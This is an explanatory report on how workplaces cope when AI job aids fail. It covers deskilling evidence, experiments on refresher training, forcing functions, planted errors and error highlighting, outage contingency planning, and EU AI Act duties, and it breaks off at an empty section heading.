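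Oh and colleagues argue that participants struggled because they had rearranged their work around AI, not because they had lost skills. Yet all ten participants said that using AI had held back their skills. The study can't show whether skill loss contributed, because nobody had tested the participants before they started using AI, and the researchers didn't grade the work they did without it. Six of the ten were students, and the closest to frontline workers were a private English teacher and a DJ. The researchers had also recruited people who depended heavily on AI, so a typical user would presumably have found the four days without it easier.

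A much larger experiment supports the finding that people turn to each other. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. Those who stopped for 14 days met more people in person and spent more time socialising. In their written answers, participants described asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

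Because people were randomly assigned, giving up AI probably caused the increase in contact. The link with asking for help is less certain because it rests on what people chose to write. The people they asked could presumably still use AI, whereas in a workplace outage, colleagues have lost the same tool and have their own queues to handle.

Surveys are less useful here. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), 15.3% of respondents said they would be significantly affected at work if AI or apps were unavailable, compared with 34.1% in their personal lives. The paper suggests that workplaces often have fallback procedures. That may be true, but the question combined AI with every other kind of app, and the diary participants had underestimated their reliance until they had to do without.

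In 2026, NYU Tandon's *Research News* published *What Happens at Work When the AI Goes Away?*, an article about a paper by Vedant Das Swain and Koustuv Saha. The paper sets out a way for organisations to imagine losing their AI, in which they choose a workplace, an event that removes the AI and what follows. It doesn't report an experiment, and its examples are fictional, so although they are plausible, they aren't evidence that such things happen. In one, a junior compliance analyst who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted risk assessments struggles when she has to write them herself. In another, an elder-care home gives up its AI system and can't piece together the spreadsheets, handwritten logs and staff knowledge it used to run on.

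### What people do when the tool stops

People usually wait for the repair first. Vlad Paic, of the Carol Davila Hospital in Bucharest, told Tidy that staff developed their offline method when they saw that the repair would not be quick. Waiting is the right choice if the fault lasts ten minutes, but nobody knows at the start how long it will last. Whether staff can wait also depends on the work, since a hospital can postpone a hip replacement for a week but can't delay treating a stroke.

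People improvise when waiting for a system to come back doesn't work. The Romanian spreadsheets and the handwritten baggage tags kept work moving and required little skill. But improvised records can cause mistakes when someone else has to read them. If each ward makes up its own drug chart, a nurse who moves between wards can easily misread a dose.

Anyone with a phone can easily switch to another tool. One diary participant usually moved from ChatGPT to Grok, another chatbot, before consulting a person. If a technician did the same during an outage, the new chatbot would give fluent answers without access to her employer's manuals, so its figure for the relief valve could be a guess. Her supervisor might not notice, because the technician would still be finishing repairs.

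Asking a colleague is safer, but experts soon run out of time. If 20 technicians each call the same senior mechanic twice a day with a ten-minute question, the calls take 400 minutes. That is most of the mechanic's working day, and the mechanic's own repairs don't get done. Two or three such calls on a normal day would hardly affect the mechanic's work.

Outages also reduce checking. Some checks stop because the failed system performed them, as Ascension's scanners did. Workers skip others to save time, much as the diary participants accepted rougher writing. Checking may stay poor after the aid comes back, because workers with a day's backlog have good reason to accept its first answer.

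### Why outages seldom reveal lost skill

Suppose the technicians in one branch finish half as many repairs as usual while their assistant is down. They may have forgotten how to diagnose faults, or they may know how but be unable to see the machines' repair histories. The branch may also have too few technicians to manage without the assistant. The repair count alone is not enough to distinguish between these causes.

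Staffing alone can cause a backlog even if nobody has lost any skill. A hypothetical call-centre team resolves 100 problems an hour unaided and 115 with an assistant, a 15% gain, which is the average that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The employer sets staffing so that the team is busy 95% of the time with the assistant, which means that about 109 problems arrive each hour. If the assistant fails for an eight-hour shift, the team falls behind by 9 problems an hour and ends the day with 72 unresolved. When the assistant returns, the team can reduce the backlog by only 6 problems an hour, so it needs another 12 working hours to catch up. A manager looking at that backlog might well conclude that the agents had become dependent on AI, although they are as capable as before.

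Missing information is easy to mistake for missing skill. A doctor who repeats a test during an outage may only be unable to find the first result. If technicians are slow even with the right manual and the full repair history in front of them, lost information isn't the reason. Few workplaces record enough during an outage to tell afterwards which was missing.

Outages also tend to come on unusual days. According to Lowden and Pye, Microsoft attributed its November failure partly to "elevated load", and an overloaded service is most likely to fail when people are busiest. Ransomware often takes out phones and email as well as other systems. Comparing workers' performance during an outage with their performance on an average day therefore makes them look less able to work without AI than they are.

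The call-centre researchers had timings from before the assistant arrived, but hospitals that went digital fifteen years ago have no comparable record of how their present staff worked on paper. These hospitals may learn more from the later weeks of a long outage than from the first day. Because relearning is quick, nurses who once used paper charts should improve sooner than colleagues who never did. Managers would still have to allow for the proper forms and extra staff that arrive in the second week and make everyone faster.

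## Tests of ways to keep skill and vigilance

If an employer finds out only during an outage which workers needed practice, it is too late to give them any. Researchers have tested several ways to keep people able to work alone, or alert to an aid's mistakes, while the aid is still running. Most studies tested one of these abilities in a single session with students or online volunteers. Employers therefore need to know how long each effect lasted and how much time and money the measure would take at work, as well as how large the effect was.

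### Refresher practice

In Frank and Kluge's plant start-up experiments, the students who forgot so much in two weeks were the quarter of the 240 participants who had no refresher. A week after training, the others spent about half an hour on one of three refreshers. One group started the plant four times with the manual beside them. Another took a test in which each student had one attempt, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on it. The third group rehearsed at a computer without running the plant, for instance by putting the steps in order and looking for errors in a written sequence.

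A week later, everyone started the plant without the manual. The table gives the share of possible mistakes that each group made.

| Version of the task | Practice | Test | Rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Last steps depend on the plant's temperature | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Practice had the best result in every version. On the fixed sequence, the practice group's error rate was barely above the 20% it had at the end of training. But no group had more than 20 students, and several of the differences between the refreshers' results could be due to chance. When the last steps depended on temperature, the test group produced more gas than the practice group (160 litres against 106), despite making more mistakes.

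Frank and Kluge found no sign that retrieval practice made the test a more effective refresher than repetition with the manual open, though the repetition group ran the plant four times and the test group only once. The comparison is still useful to an employer because both refreshers took half an hour.

Medical studies have waited longer than a week to test a refresher. *Impact of a 3-Month Recall Using High-Fidelity Simulation or Screen-Based Simulation* describes a randomised trial in which doctors training in anaesthesia and intensive care learned to resuscitate newborn babies. Those who had a refresher after three months remembered more at six months than those who had none, whether the refresher used a lifelike simulation or one on a screen.

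In another study of newborn resuscitation, *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students' average practical score fell from 16.3 at one refresher to 14.8 at the start of the next, two months later. Over the same period, their written score rose from 16.6 to 17.6, and they began ventilating the baby about 13 seconds sooner. An employer who tested only knowledge and speed would have missed the decline in practical skill.

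Skills that people almost never use may need refreshers for as long as they stay in the job. *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* compared emergency doctors who had trained at different times in rare procedures on children. Performance was 15% lower six months after training. After four years, it was no better than that of doctors who had never trained. Nobody has established an ideal interval between refreshers, and these results suggest it would vary widely between tasks.

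The trials closest to industrial frontline work took place in the chemical industry, which has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. In *What should I do now?*, 24 trainee chemical technicians practised for emergencies in virtual reality, and they made fewer errors and responded faster. Another 45 people practised teamwork for when something goes wrong by playing a game on the job over three sessions. They used more of those team skills afterwards, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so the change may have come from being more aware of being watched. Still, this game is the only measure here that comes close to addressing the third part of fallback competence, keeping work going when a system fails.

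A simple refresher, such as watching a video, can bring a skill back, according to Ruhr University Bochum's description of a review of studies in high-risk industries. Less experienced employees benefit more from hands-on practice than from going over the task mentally, so a video is probably a poor choice for new hires.

### Feedback and questions during the work

A refresher takes people away from their work, so another approach is to have them practise while they use the aid. The maths tutor with safeguards did this by withholding answers, but workers with customers waiting may need those answers. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) therefore left answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them.

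In one experiment, 704 adults in Britain practised ten fraction problems and then solved six more alone. Most had an AI assistant during practice, which gave hints by default and the complete answer only on request. Some of them also received metacognitive feedback, a short message after each problem to help them judge their own thinking and learning. It described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for practice, and what to notice about their own understanding on the next problem. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no more than hints, but only 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer.

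| Practice with | Asked for the complete answer | Solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI | 18% of problems | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

People who received feedback did not clearly do better than those who had practised without AI. The two feedback groups together solved about 66% of the final problems, and the group without AI solved 65%. Feedback does seem to have helped people who practised with AI, since the two AI groups that didn't get it solved about 60%. But this result is fragile, because the difference is statistically significant only when testing solely for an improvement, as Maier and colleagues had decided in advance to do, and part of it comes from the points group's low score.

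The feedback also had little harm to undo, since the difference between the AI group and the group without AI could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of the AI group ever asked for a complete answer, whereas most AI users in the fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues mainly wanted answers. An assistant that offers a hint first may therefore achieve much of what the feedback was meant to achieve. Maier and colleagues can't confirm this, because none of their groups had an assistant that gave complete answers straight away.

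The feedback mainly interrupted a habit. After asking for one complete answer, people without feedback asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with it. The points made people use the assistant less, but when they did use it, they still mostly wanted the answer. A manager who rewards technicians for avoiding an aid might likewise lose the benefit of its hints without gaining much skill. (The points weren't worth any money, so a bonus might work differently.)

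The experiment can't show whether the effect lasts, because the final problems came right after the practice. Participants also knew from the start that they would have to work alone at the end. A technician who will never face such a test may feel no need to change, even after reading that her assistant named the fault in all of her last eight repairs.

Instructions can also include questions. Zhang, Yan and Suzuki (2025), in *From Following to Understanding*, tried this with an augmented reality headset that guided people through making coffee and wiring a circuit. With help from nine volunteers, they chose three kinds of question: those that challenge an assumption, those that connect a step to its result, and those about what would happen in a different situation. For example, someone assembling furniture might have to think about why the screws should be tightened evenly.

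Sixteen other people then worked with and without these questions. With the questions, they scored significantly higher on a quiz about the task and asked for more information of their own accord. The quiz tested whether they understood the circuit, but not whether they could wire it without the headset. Still, the questions are easy to add, and they suit the rental-yard technician, who does the repair by hand but mostly misses the reasoning behind it.

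### Thinking before the advice appears

To catch a wrong instruction, a worker needs something to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that give people a reason or time to form their own view. Online participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photos.

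Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used what the researchers called a cognitive forcing function. They either decided first and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The table covers 199 people's choices of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing design |
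|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People were able to do the task without AI, getting about half of the hard questions right. When the AI gave wrong advice, they got only 8% right. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss without reducing overall accuracy, so people weren't simply rejecting more advice.

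The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. An employer might still prefer deciding first because it makes workers recall what they know and leaves a record of what they thought before they saw the advice, as Penda Health's patient notes do. The experiment took about 15 minutes and didn't measure whether anyone's skill improved.

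People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still defer to it too easily. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) had participants work through 30 problems in a row, answering each one alone before seeing the AI's advice. Doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions, and other people answered science questions. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the AI gave a wrong diagnosis that differed from the doctor's first answer, doctors switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower.

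Srinivasan and Thomason then adapted the advice to the rating. If trust was above 8, the AI added a reason why its answer might be wrong, which cut the acceptance of wrong advice at those moments by 10–23%. If trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer instead, which cut the rejection of correct advice by 13–31%. In a version with only science questions, a ten-second pause after the advice also helped people whose trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help those whose trust was low.

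Arguments that appeared every time worked less well. Doctors made worse decisions when the AI always gave arguments for its answer than when it gave only the answer. People who trusted an overconfident AI did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none.

The method requires an estimate of how much the worker trusts the aid at that moment, which Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't infer accurately from people's behaviour. A call-centre agent won't rate her trust after every chat. Few workers learn the correct answer after each decision, so their trust may have little to do with how often the aid is right. Each group also had only 20 doctors, and they worked from written cases without a patient present.

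### Short spells without the aid

Handing the task back to people for a while is a more drastic measure. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using much the same simulator tasks as the 1992 experiment in three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges from the automatic system for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had missed too many of the system's failures did so. The remaining participants had the automatic system throughout.

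Everyone was poor at catching the system's failures for the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then worked manually for ten minutes caught significantly more failures afterward than people who had used automation all along. The improvement lasted for the rest of the experiment, another 40 minutes with the automation on.

For a technician, a similar share of the working day would mean diagnosing about one machine in nine without the assistant. This could also protect her unaided skill, but the experiment tested only monitoring. A measured benefit of 40 minutes is weak support for a yearly schedule, and nobody knows whether one day of manual work each month would keep people alert for the rest of the month.

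Asking only the workers who are worst at catching errors to work by hand doesn't affect everyone else's output. But the employer first has to identify those workers, and in most workplaces the only way to do that is to plant errors and see who misses them.

### Planted errors

Airports already do this on a large scale with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, typically 1–4% of bag images. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the false image, in case it also holds a real threat. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has also used the method, and its *Threat Image Projection* lists keeping officers "focused and attentive" as one of the aims.

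Planting images of threats is meant to make screeners look harder by making threats less rare and giving screeners feedback. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, tested instead whether scores on these images are a good measure of a screener's ability. It analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 working screeners saw over four years at a European airport. Screeners with better scores were also better at stopping people whom the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. Earlier evidence was mixed, with a moderate link in one set of data and none in another.

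Planted errors can show who detects threats well, but this study doesn't show that they improve anyone's detection. It had no comparison group of screeners without planted images, and such a group would be hard to find where the rules require planted images.

The number of planted errors is a bigger obstacle for other employers. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. If the number of images is multiplied by *k*, the reliability changes from *r* to:

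k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Psychologists recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. By this formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390. Screeners at this airport saw an average of more than 1,600 each over the four years. A technician who asks her assistant ten questions a day, with errors planted in 3% of the answers, would need about 16 months to see even 100 planted errors. Her employer could assess the branch as a whole much sooner than it could assess her.

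Planted errors are also more dangerous in an AI job aid than in baggage screening, because the technician who misses a planted pressure of 240 bar sets a real valve to it, whereas a missed false gun leaves the bag as safe as it was before. Where workers accept advice on a screen, software can prevent the harm by, for example, stopping a call-centre agent's reply before the customer sees it, but it can't stop the technician from turning a valve. For work like hers, it would be safer to plant the errors in practice cases, though people may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

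Planted errors, even harmless ones, make the aid seem less reliable. If an assistant is wrong 1% of the time and the employer plants errors in another 3% of its answers, technicians see about four times as many wrong answers as the assistant gives on its own, and they may start to reject good advice. Telling them afterwards which errors were planted should help, but a technician who has caught a dozen planted errors might assume the next error is also a test and not report it. Making planted errors realistic is also difficult. Screeners at one airport thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic.

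Employers outside security are now hearing the same advice. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a consultant's suggestion that companies occasionally insert errors into AI output, record whether reviewers notice, and share the results anonymously with the team. This recommendation may be sensible, but it is not a finding.

### Highlights, explanations and source links

An employer can point people to where errors might be instead of testing whether they find them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a trial by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. The participants were 140 Accenture research staff (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). They wrote two company summaries from text that ChatGPT had produced.

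One group saw the text unmarked. A second saw possible errors in orange and a list of omitted facts in blue. A third saw these markings plus passages that matched reliable sources, in purple. People without highlighting missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second than people with it. They found 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% for the group with orange and blue markings and 48% for the group with all three colours.

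The purple passages seem to have been a waste of time. People who saw them took 43% longer than people who saw no markings on the first summary and 61% longer on the second, but found no more omissions than people who saw only the error markings. The group with only error markings took no significant extra time.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The highlighting tool was hypothetical, and people helped choose what it marked. A real tool would miss some errors and mark some correct passages. The researchers deliberately left a few errors unmarked, but the article doesn't give the number each group caught. Employers need that figure most, because workers who get used to highlights may stop reading the unmarked text.

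Highlighting also doesn't appear to teach people anything. All three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they were now more aware of the errors to look for. Chakraborty reads this as overconfidence, but it could just as well mean that people knew the highlights had found the errors for them. Under either reading, there is no reason to expect people to find more errors once the highlights are gone.

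Explanations and links to sources are the most common safeguards in AI job aids, and they are useful for catching errors only when checking is quicker than doing the task again. Suppose a task takes *r* minutes without the aid, checking an answer takes *c* minutes, and a share *e* of the answers is wrong. If the worker checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones, she spends *c* + *e* × *r* minutes on each. She saves time only if:

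c < (1 − e) × r

If an aid is wrong 5% of the time and a task takes 20 minutes without it, checking the aid's answers saves time only if each check takes less than 19 minutes, because redoing the wrong ones adds an average of one minute per task. If checking takes longer, a worker might as well ignore the aid, but in practice she is more likely to accept the answer unchecked, which takes no time.

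A link to the right manual page can pass this test easily. The technician might need 15 minutes to find a relief pressure on her own, but only two to open the link and compare the manual's cover with the plate on the machine. A link may not help her check a diagnosis. If the assistant's diagnosis is a worn pump, a page listing worn pumps as a cause of slow booms doesn't show that this pump is worn. To find out, she would have to fit her gauges and run the same tests she would have run without the assistant.

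The meal experiment shows how an explanation can fail in this way. When the AI was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and its explanation listed how much carbohydrate people would save by replacing a different ingredient. That list didn't reveal the mistake, so people could check the answer only by finding the right ingredient in the photo, which was the original task. This is probably why so few people with explanations got those questions right.

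Checking an AI's work might also cost a bank more than having a person do the whole job, an AI expert told American Banker. He gave the hypothetical example of loan documents that an AI prepares in three minutes and a person then takes 11 hours to verify.

### Slower work and clicking through

Most of these measures add friction by deliberately making the aid slower or harder to use. The time lost depends on how often workers consult it. A ten-second pause would take ten minutes a day from a call-centre agent who reads 60 suggestions, but less than a minute from a technician who asks five questions. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole passes on advice from the MIT and Accenture team to add friction only where the risk calls for it. For the technician, the aid could pause before showing pressures but not part numbers.

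Workers may also dislike friction. However, participants in the meal experiment were not significantly less willing to use the forcing designs, although they rated them as more complex, and highlighting made no significant difference to Accenture staff's willingness to use AI. Popularity is a poor way to choose between designs, because people in the meal experiment who liked and trusted the AI tended to do worse when it was wrong.

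The more serious worry is that workers will click through without thinking. A technician who has to enter her own diagnosis first can type "pump" every time and go straight to the answer. The software can't distinguish a lazy guess from a considered one, and a worker in a hurry has an incentive to guess. None of these friction trials lasted long enough to show how soon people would start doing this. Arguments that appear every time had a weaker effect, which suggests that it could happen quickly.

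An employer could at least check whether technicians are thinking about their first diagnoses. If a technician's first diagnoses are all the same, or agree with the final repair no more often than chance, she probably isn't. The same records would also show whether her diagnoses were improving, which none of the experiments on deciding first has measured.

| Measure | Ability it protects | Setting of the main trial | Effect | How long the effect lasted | Tried on frontline workers? |
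|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refresher practice | Unaided performance | Students starting a simulated plant | 26–35% mistakes, against 53–67% without a refresher | At least one week; three months in a medical trial | Yes, on doctors in training and trainee chemical technicians |
| Feedback on use of the assistant | Unaided performance | Online adults doing fractions | About 66% solved alone, against 60% without feedback and 65% without AI | Tested only straight after practice | No |
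| Reflective questions | Understanding of the task | 16 people making coffee and wiring circuits | Higher quiz scores | Tested only in the same study session | No |
| Deciding first, waiting or clicking for advice | Error detection | Online adults choosing ingredients | 27% right when the AI was wrong, against 8% with explanations alone | Tested only during use | No |
| Advice adapted to trust | Error detection | Doctors and other adults, on written problems | Acceptance of wrong advice down 10–23% when trust was high | Tested only during use | Doctors, but not with patients |
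| Short spells of manual work | Error detection | Flight simulator | More automation failures caught | Up to 40 minutes | Only in a simulator |
| Planted errors | Measures error detection; not shown to improve it | 728 airport screeners at work | Scores predicted results in tests with real items | Not applicable | Yes |
| Highlighting of possible errors | Error detection | 140 research staff at Accenture | 54% of omissions found, against 17% without highlighting | Tested only during use | No, office staff |

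## Planning a deployment that can run without the aid

All of these measures take working time, and an employer that applied them to every task would lose much of the time the aid saves. Some skills may not need protecting, since Pedersen and colleagues measured no clear loss after doctors stopped using their aid. An employer should therefore choose which skills to keep before planning any practice.

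### Choosing which skills to keep

The choice depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do, how soon someone has to act, and whether workers can get the answer elsewhere. The table applies these criteria to some typical tasks.

| Task | Harm from a mistake | Time before someone must act | Source other than the aid | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a machine safe when a hose bursts | Serious injury | Seconds | None in time | Every technician can do it from memory |
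| Recognising that an infant needs hospital care | Death | Minutes to hours | A colleague, if one is on duty | Every clinician can do it unaided |
| Setting a relief valve | A burst hose | Hours | The manual and the machine's plate | Every technician checks the figure, and nobody memorises it |
| Diagnosing a slow boom | A lost day's rental | Hours | The manual or a senior mechanic | Enough technicians on each shift can do it |
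| Explaining an unusual charge on a phone bill | An annoyed customer | A day or two | The billing team | Agents can take the details and ring back |
| Writing up a finished repair | A late invoice | Days | Not needed | Nothing |

Employers can easily overestimate how much help workers will get from other sources when the assistant is unavailable. A senior mechanic is no help if he has come to depend on the assistant too, and neither is a manual behind the same login.

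Sorting tasks by how well AI does them helps an employer see where an aid will save time, but not what happens when it stops. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* places clinical tasks on a scale from human-centred work to full automation, and names documentation, billing and scheduling as work that AI can help automate. But scheduling failures can be serious. Delta cancelled thousands of flights when its crew-matching software couldn't keep up.

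### When it makes sense to let a skill go

The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel are among those who have argued in the medical journal JAMA that keeping clinicians involved will soon do more harm than good. According to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, they argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that AI alone could outperform physicians who use it. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) summarises their view more cautiously, as "quite possibly" true in some parts of health care.

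If they are right, keeping clinicians in practice takes hours and may also make them confident enough to overrule a better aid. But their argument only covers times when the AI is running. A hospital whose AI outperforms its doctors still needs a plan for when the AI fails, and the better the AI is, the more the hospital loses during a failure.

*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports concerns that calculators, the usual precedent for letting a skill go, are an imperfect comparison because AI is moving into judgement, interpretation and communication. Most AI job aids can also give a plausible wrong answer to a correctly entered question, which a calculator almost never does. A single failure can stop many of these aids at once, whereas a flat battery stops only one calculator.

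A second aid from another supplier can make up for some of this. Suppose each of two aids is down for a share *p* of the time, and a share *c* of that downtime has a cause that affects both, such as a failure at a cloud provider or in the company's login system. The share of time when both are down is then about:

c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²

In a hypothetical example, two aids are each down 1% of the time. Both would be down at once for less than an hour a year if their outages were independent, but for about 27 hours a year if 30% of each aid's downtime had a shared cause.

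An employer can also let workers lose a skill if the work can stop safely, as it usually can at the rental yard. Workers there still need to know how to stop safely, which includes recognising an unsafe machine and lowering a raised boom.

A second aid or a safe stop helps only if someone notices the error. Two assistants that search the same badly labelled manuals may both wrongly recommend 240 bar, and a technician who sees them agree will probably trust the figure more. Where an error could go unnoticed and hurt someone, the employer needs people who can recognise it, even if they no longer do the whole task themselves.

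Letting a skill go also gets harder to reverse over time, as the workers who once had it leave.

### Preparing for an outage

Hospitals have the most detailed published advice on working through an outage. *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide from ONC, the US government's health-IT office, covers the loss of electronic patient records, but much of it also applies to AI job aids.

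First, someone has to declare the outage. ONC recommends a written policy that sets out when to do so, who takes charge and how often staff will get updates. Messages should go by a route that doesn't rely on the failed system, such as a mobile-phone call tree. ONC advises large hospitals to activate the full backup site before an unplanned failure has lasted two hours. An employer with an AI job aid could set a limit of a few minutes for switching to a manual, because that is much easier than moving a hospital's records to another site.

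ONC also treats an unacceptably slow system as a kind of downtime. An AI job aid that has lost access to the manuals may keep answering, so the employer could have software send it a test question every few minutes and switch it off if the answer is wrong or doesn't cite its source.

Workers then need materials they can use without the aid. ONC recommends keeping enough paper forms in each care area to last at least eight hours. It also recommends a read-only copy of the records that updates at least hourly and that staff test weekly. Staff also need the login for that copy, which may differ from their usual one. The technician similarly needs approved procedures on her tablet that open without a network connection. Each should show its date and the serial numbers it covers, since an old copy could give her an outdated setting.

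If the employer pays for a second aid, it should list what both aids depend on, including the network, the login system, the cloud provider and the document index. ONC recommends that hospitals keep a similar list of connections between systems and review it every six or twelve months. The employer can test its list by switching off one shared part at a time and seeing what else stops.

Managers should also decide in advance which work will wait during an outage. A call centre might handle only lost service and suspected fraud, and take callback numbers for everything else. Without such a rule, workers take jobs in the order they arrive, and the few who can work unaided may spend their time on trivial ones.

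Every shift needs enough of those people, including nights and weekends. ONC warns that many organisations are likely to have employees who don't know how to work on paper. It recommends training and testing staff, giving them a small reference card, and holding an unannounced drill at least once a year. A drill during real work can do harm, so a supervisor should keep access to the aid and be able to end the drill.

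Work done during an outage needs extra checking. CRICO's *EHR Downtime* suggests that hospital staff verify each other's orders and calculations by hand where appropriate, and explain paper forms in person when they pass them on. Once the system is back, ONC wants hospitals to enter the paper records and match any temporary patient numbers to the right people. A repair team could mark every job it did unaided and have a second technician re-check those jobs, starting with the safety settings. Asking the assistant to check them isn't enough, because when its answer differs from the technician's, either could be wrong.

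### What employers do now

Few employers seem to have planned for this. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports a survey of 70 senior executives by the consulting firm BCG. Only one in ten companies had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against deskilling, and a third had not explicitly discussed it. Half of the executives said they were already seeing deskilling, though managers are poorly placed to notice it.

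At Shell, junior staff have to frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis before they use AI to refine it. Goel and colleagues report better questions, clearer reasons for decisions and faster progress towards independent work, but they give no figures or comparison group. The rule seems to suit analysts, who may have hours for a problem, but a technician with a queue of machines would need a much shorter version.

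Besides Shell's rule, Singh and colleagues mention several others, including settings without AI, access in stages, and a minimum number of unaided cases before a worker gets access. For these they cite a 2026 JAMA article on clinical expertise by Keren, Desai and West. Nobody has established what the minimum number of cases should be. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial admitted only doctors who had done at least 100 procedures, but the purpose was to ensure adequate technique, and the trial didn't test whether the requirement protects skill.

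Goel and colleagues describe an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month, with case discussions, design assignments and team reviews. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for clinicians. Frontline workers would probably gain more from practising the tasks they would face in an outage than from general discussion.

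Some other organisations practise detecting AI errors by putting hallucinations and unexpected answers into training modules to see how employees respond. At CNIL, France's data protection authority, managers assess how well employees challenge AI output. Managers who do this should also count how often employees challenge output that is correct.

Assessment can also backfire. Salesforce found that changing its evaluations and its technology at the same time made employees anxious and distorted their performance. An employer might therefore run its first unaided tests without consequences for individual workers.

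### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU AI Act doesn't directly require employers to ensure that workers can still do their jobs without AI, but some of its duties will be hard to meet if workers can't. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the Act's timetable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2025, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

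Article 4 of the EU AI Act already requires nearly every employer that uses an AI job aid to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, but employers no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a sufficient level.

Stricter duties will apply to employers that use "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets them out. These employers must:

- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
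- monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them
- inform affected workers and their representatives before using it at work

The duty to suspend a risky system means that an employer may have to switch off its own job aid. If its workers can't manage without the aid, the employer will be under pressure to keep it running when it should be suspended.

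These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. They apply to a system already in use by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a supplier often replaces the model underlying an existing assistant, whether the duties apply may depend on what counts as a significant change.

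Many AI job aids will probably not be high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the areas Annex III covers, and a repair assistant is in none of them. But the employment category includes AI for monitoring and evaluating workers, so an assistant could become high-risk if an employer uses it to score individual technicians.

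For regulated products, an AI system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance doesn't count as a safety component, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety does. The new regulation also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act, including Article 26, doesn't apply. An assistant built into an excavator would therefore come mainly under machinery law, but an AI aid that is part of a medical device may well be high-risk.

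IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises companies to keep an approved note explaining why each system is or isn't high-risk. It also says that an organisation chart is not enough to document human oversight. Results from unaided tests and seeded errors would be better evidence that the people on the chart are competent.

In the United States, ONC's contingency guide is one of eight SAFER Guides. ONC states that the guides are not for legal compliance, but it labels some practices "required" because a federal rule already mandates them. Training and testing staff on downtime procedures is labelled required, but the yearly unannounced drill is only one way ONC suggests doing it. The contingency guide covers records systems, and ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025) describes new material on AI-enabled systems in a separate guide to organisations' responsibilities.

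The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals more directly with unaided skill. In a 2013 safety alert, it encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate, and it added recommendations in a 2022 advisory circular on managing an aircraft's flight path. Both documents are advisory, but the FAA's binding training regulations require airline pilots to practise tasks such as flying an instrument arrival by hand and coping with unreliable airspeed readings.

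### A worked plan for 40 technicians

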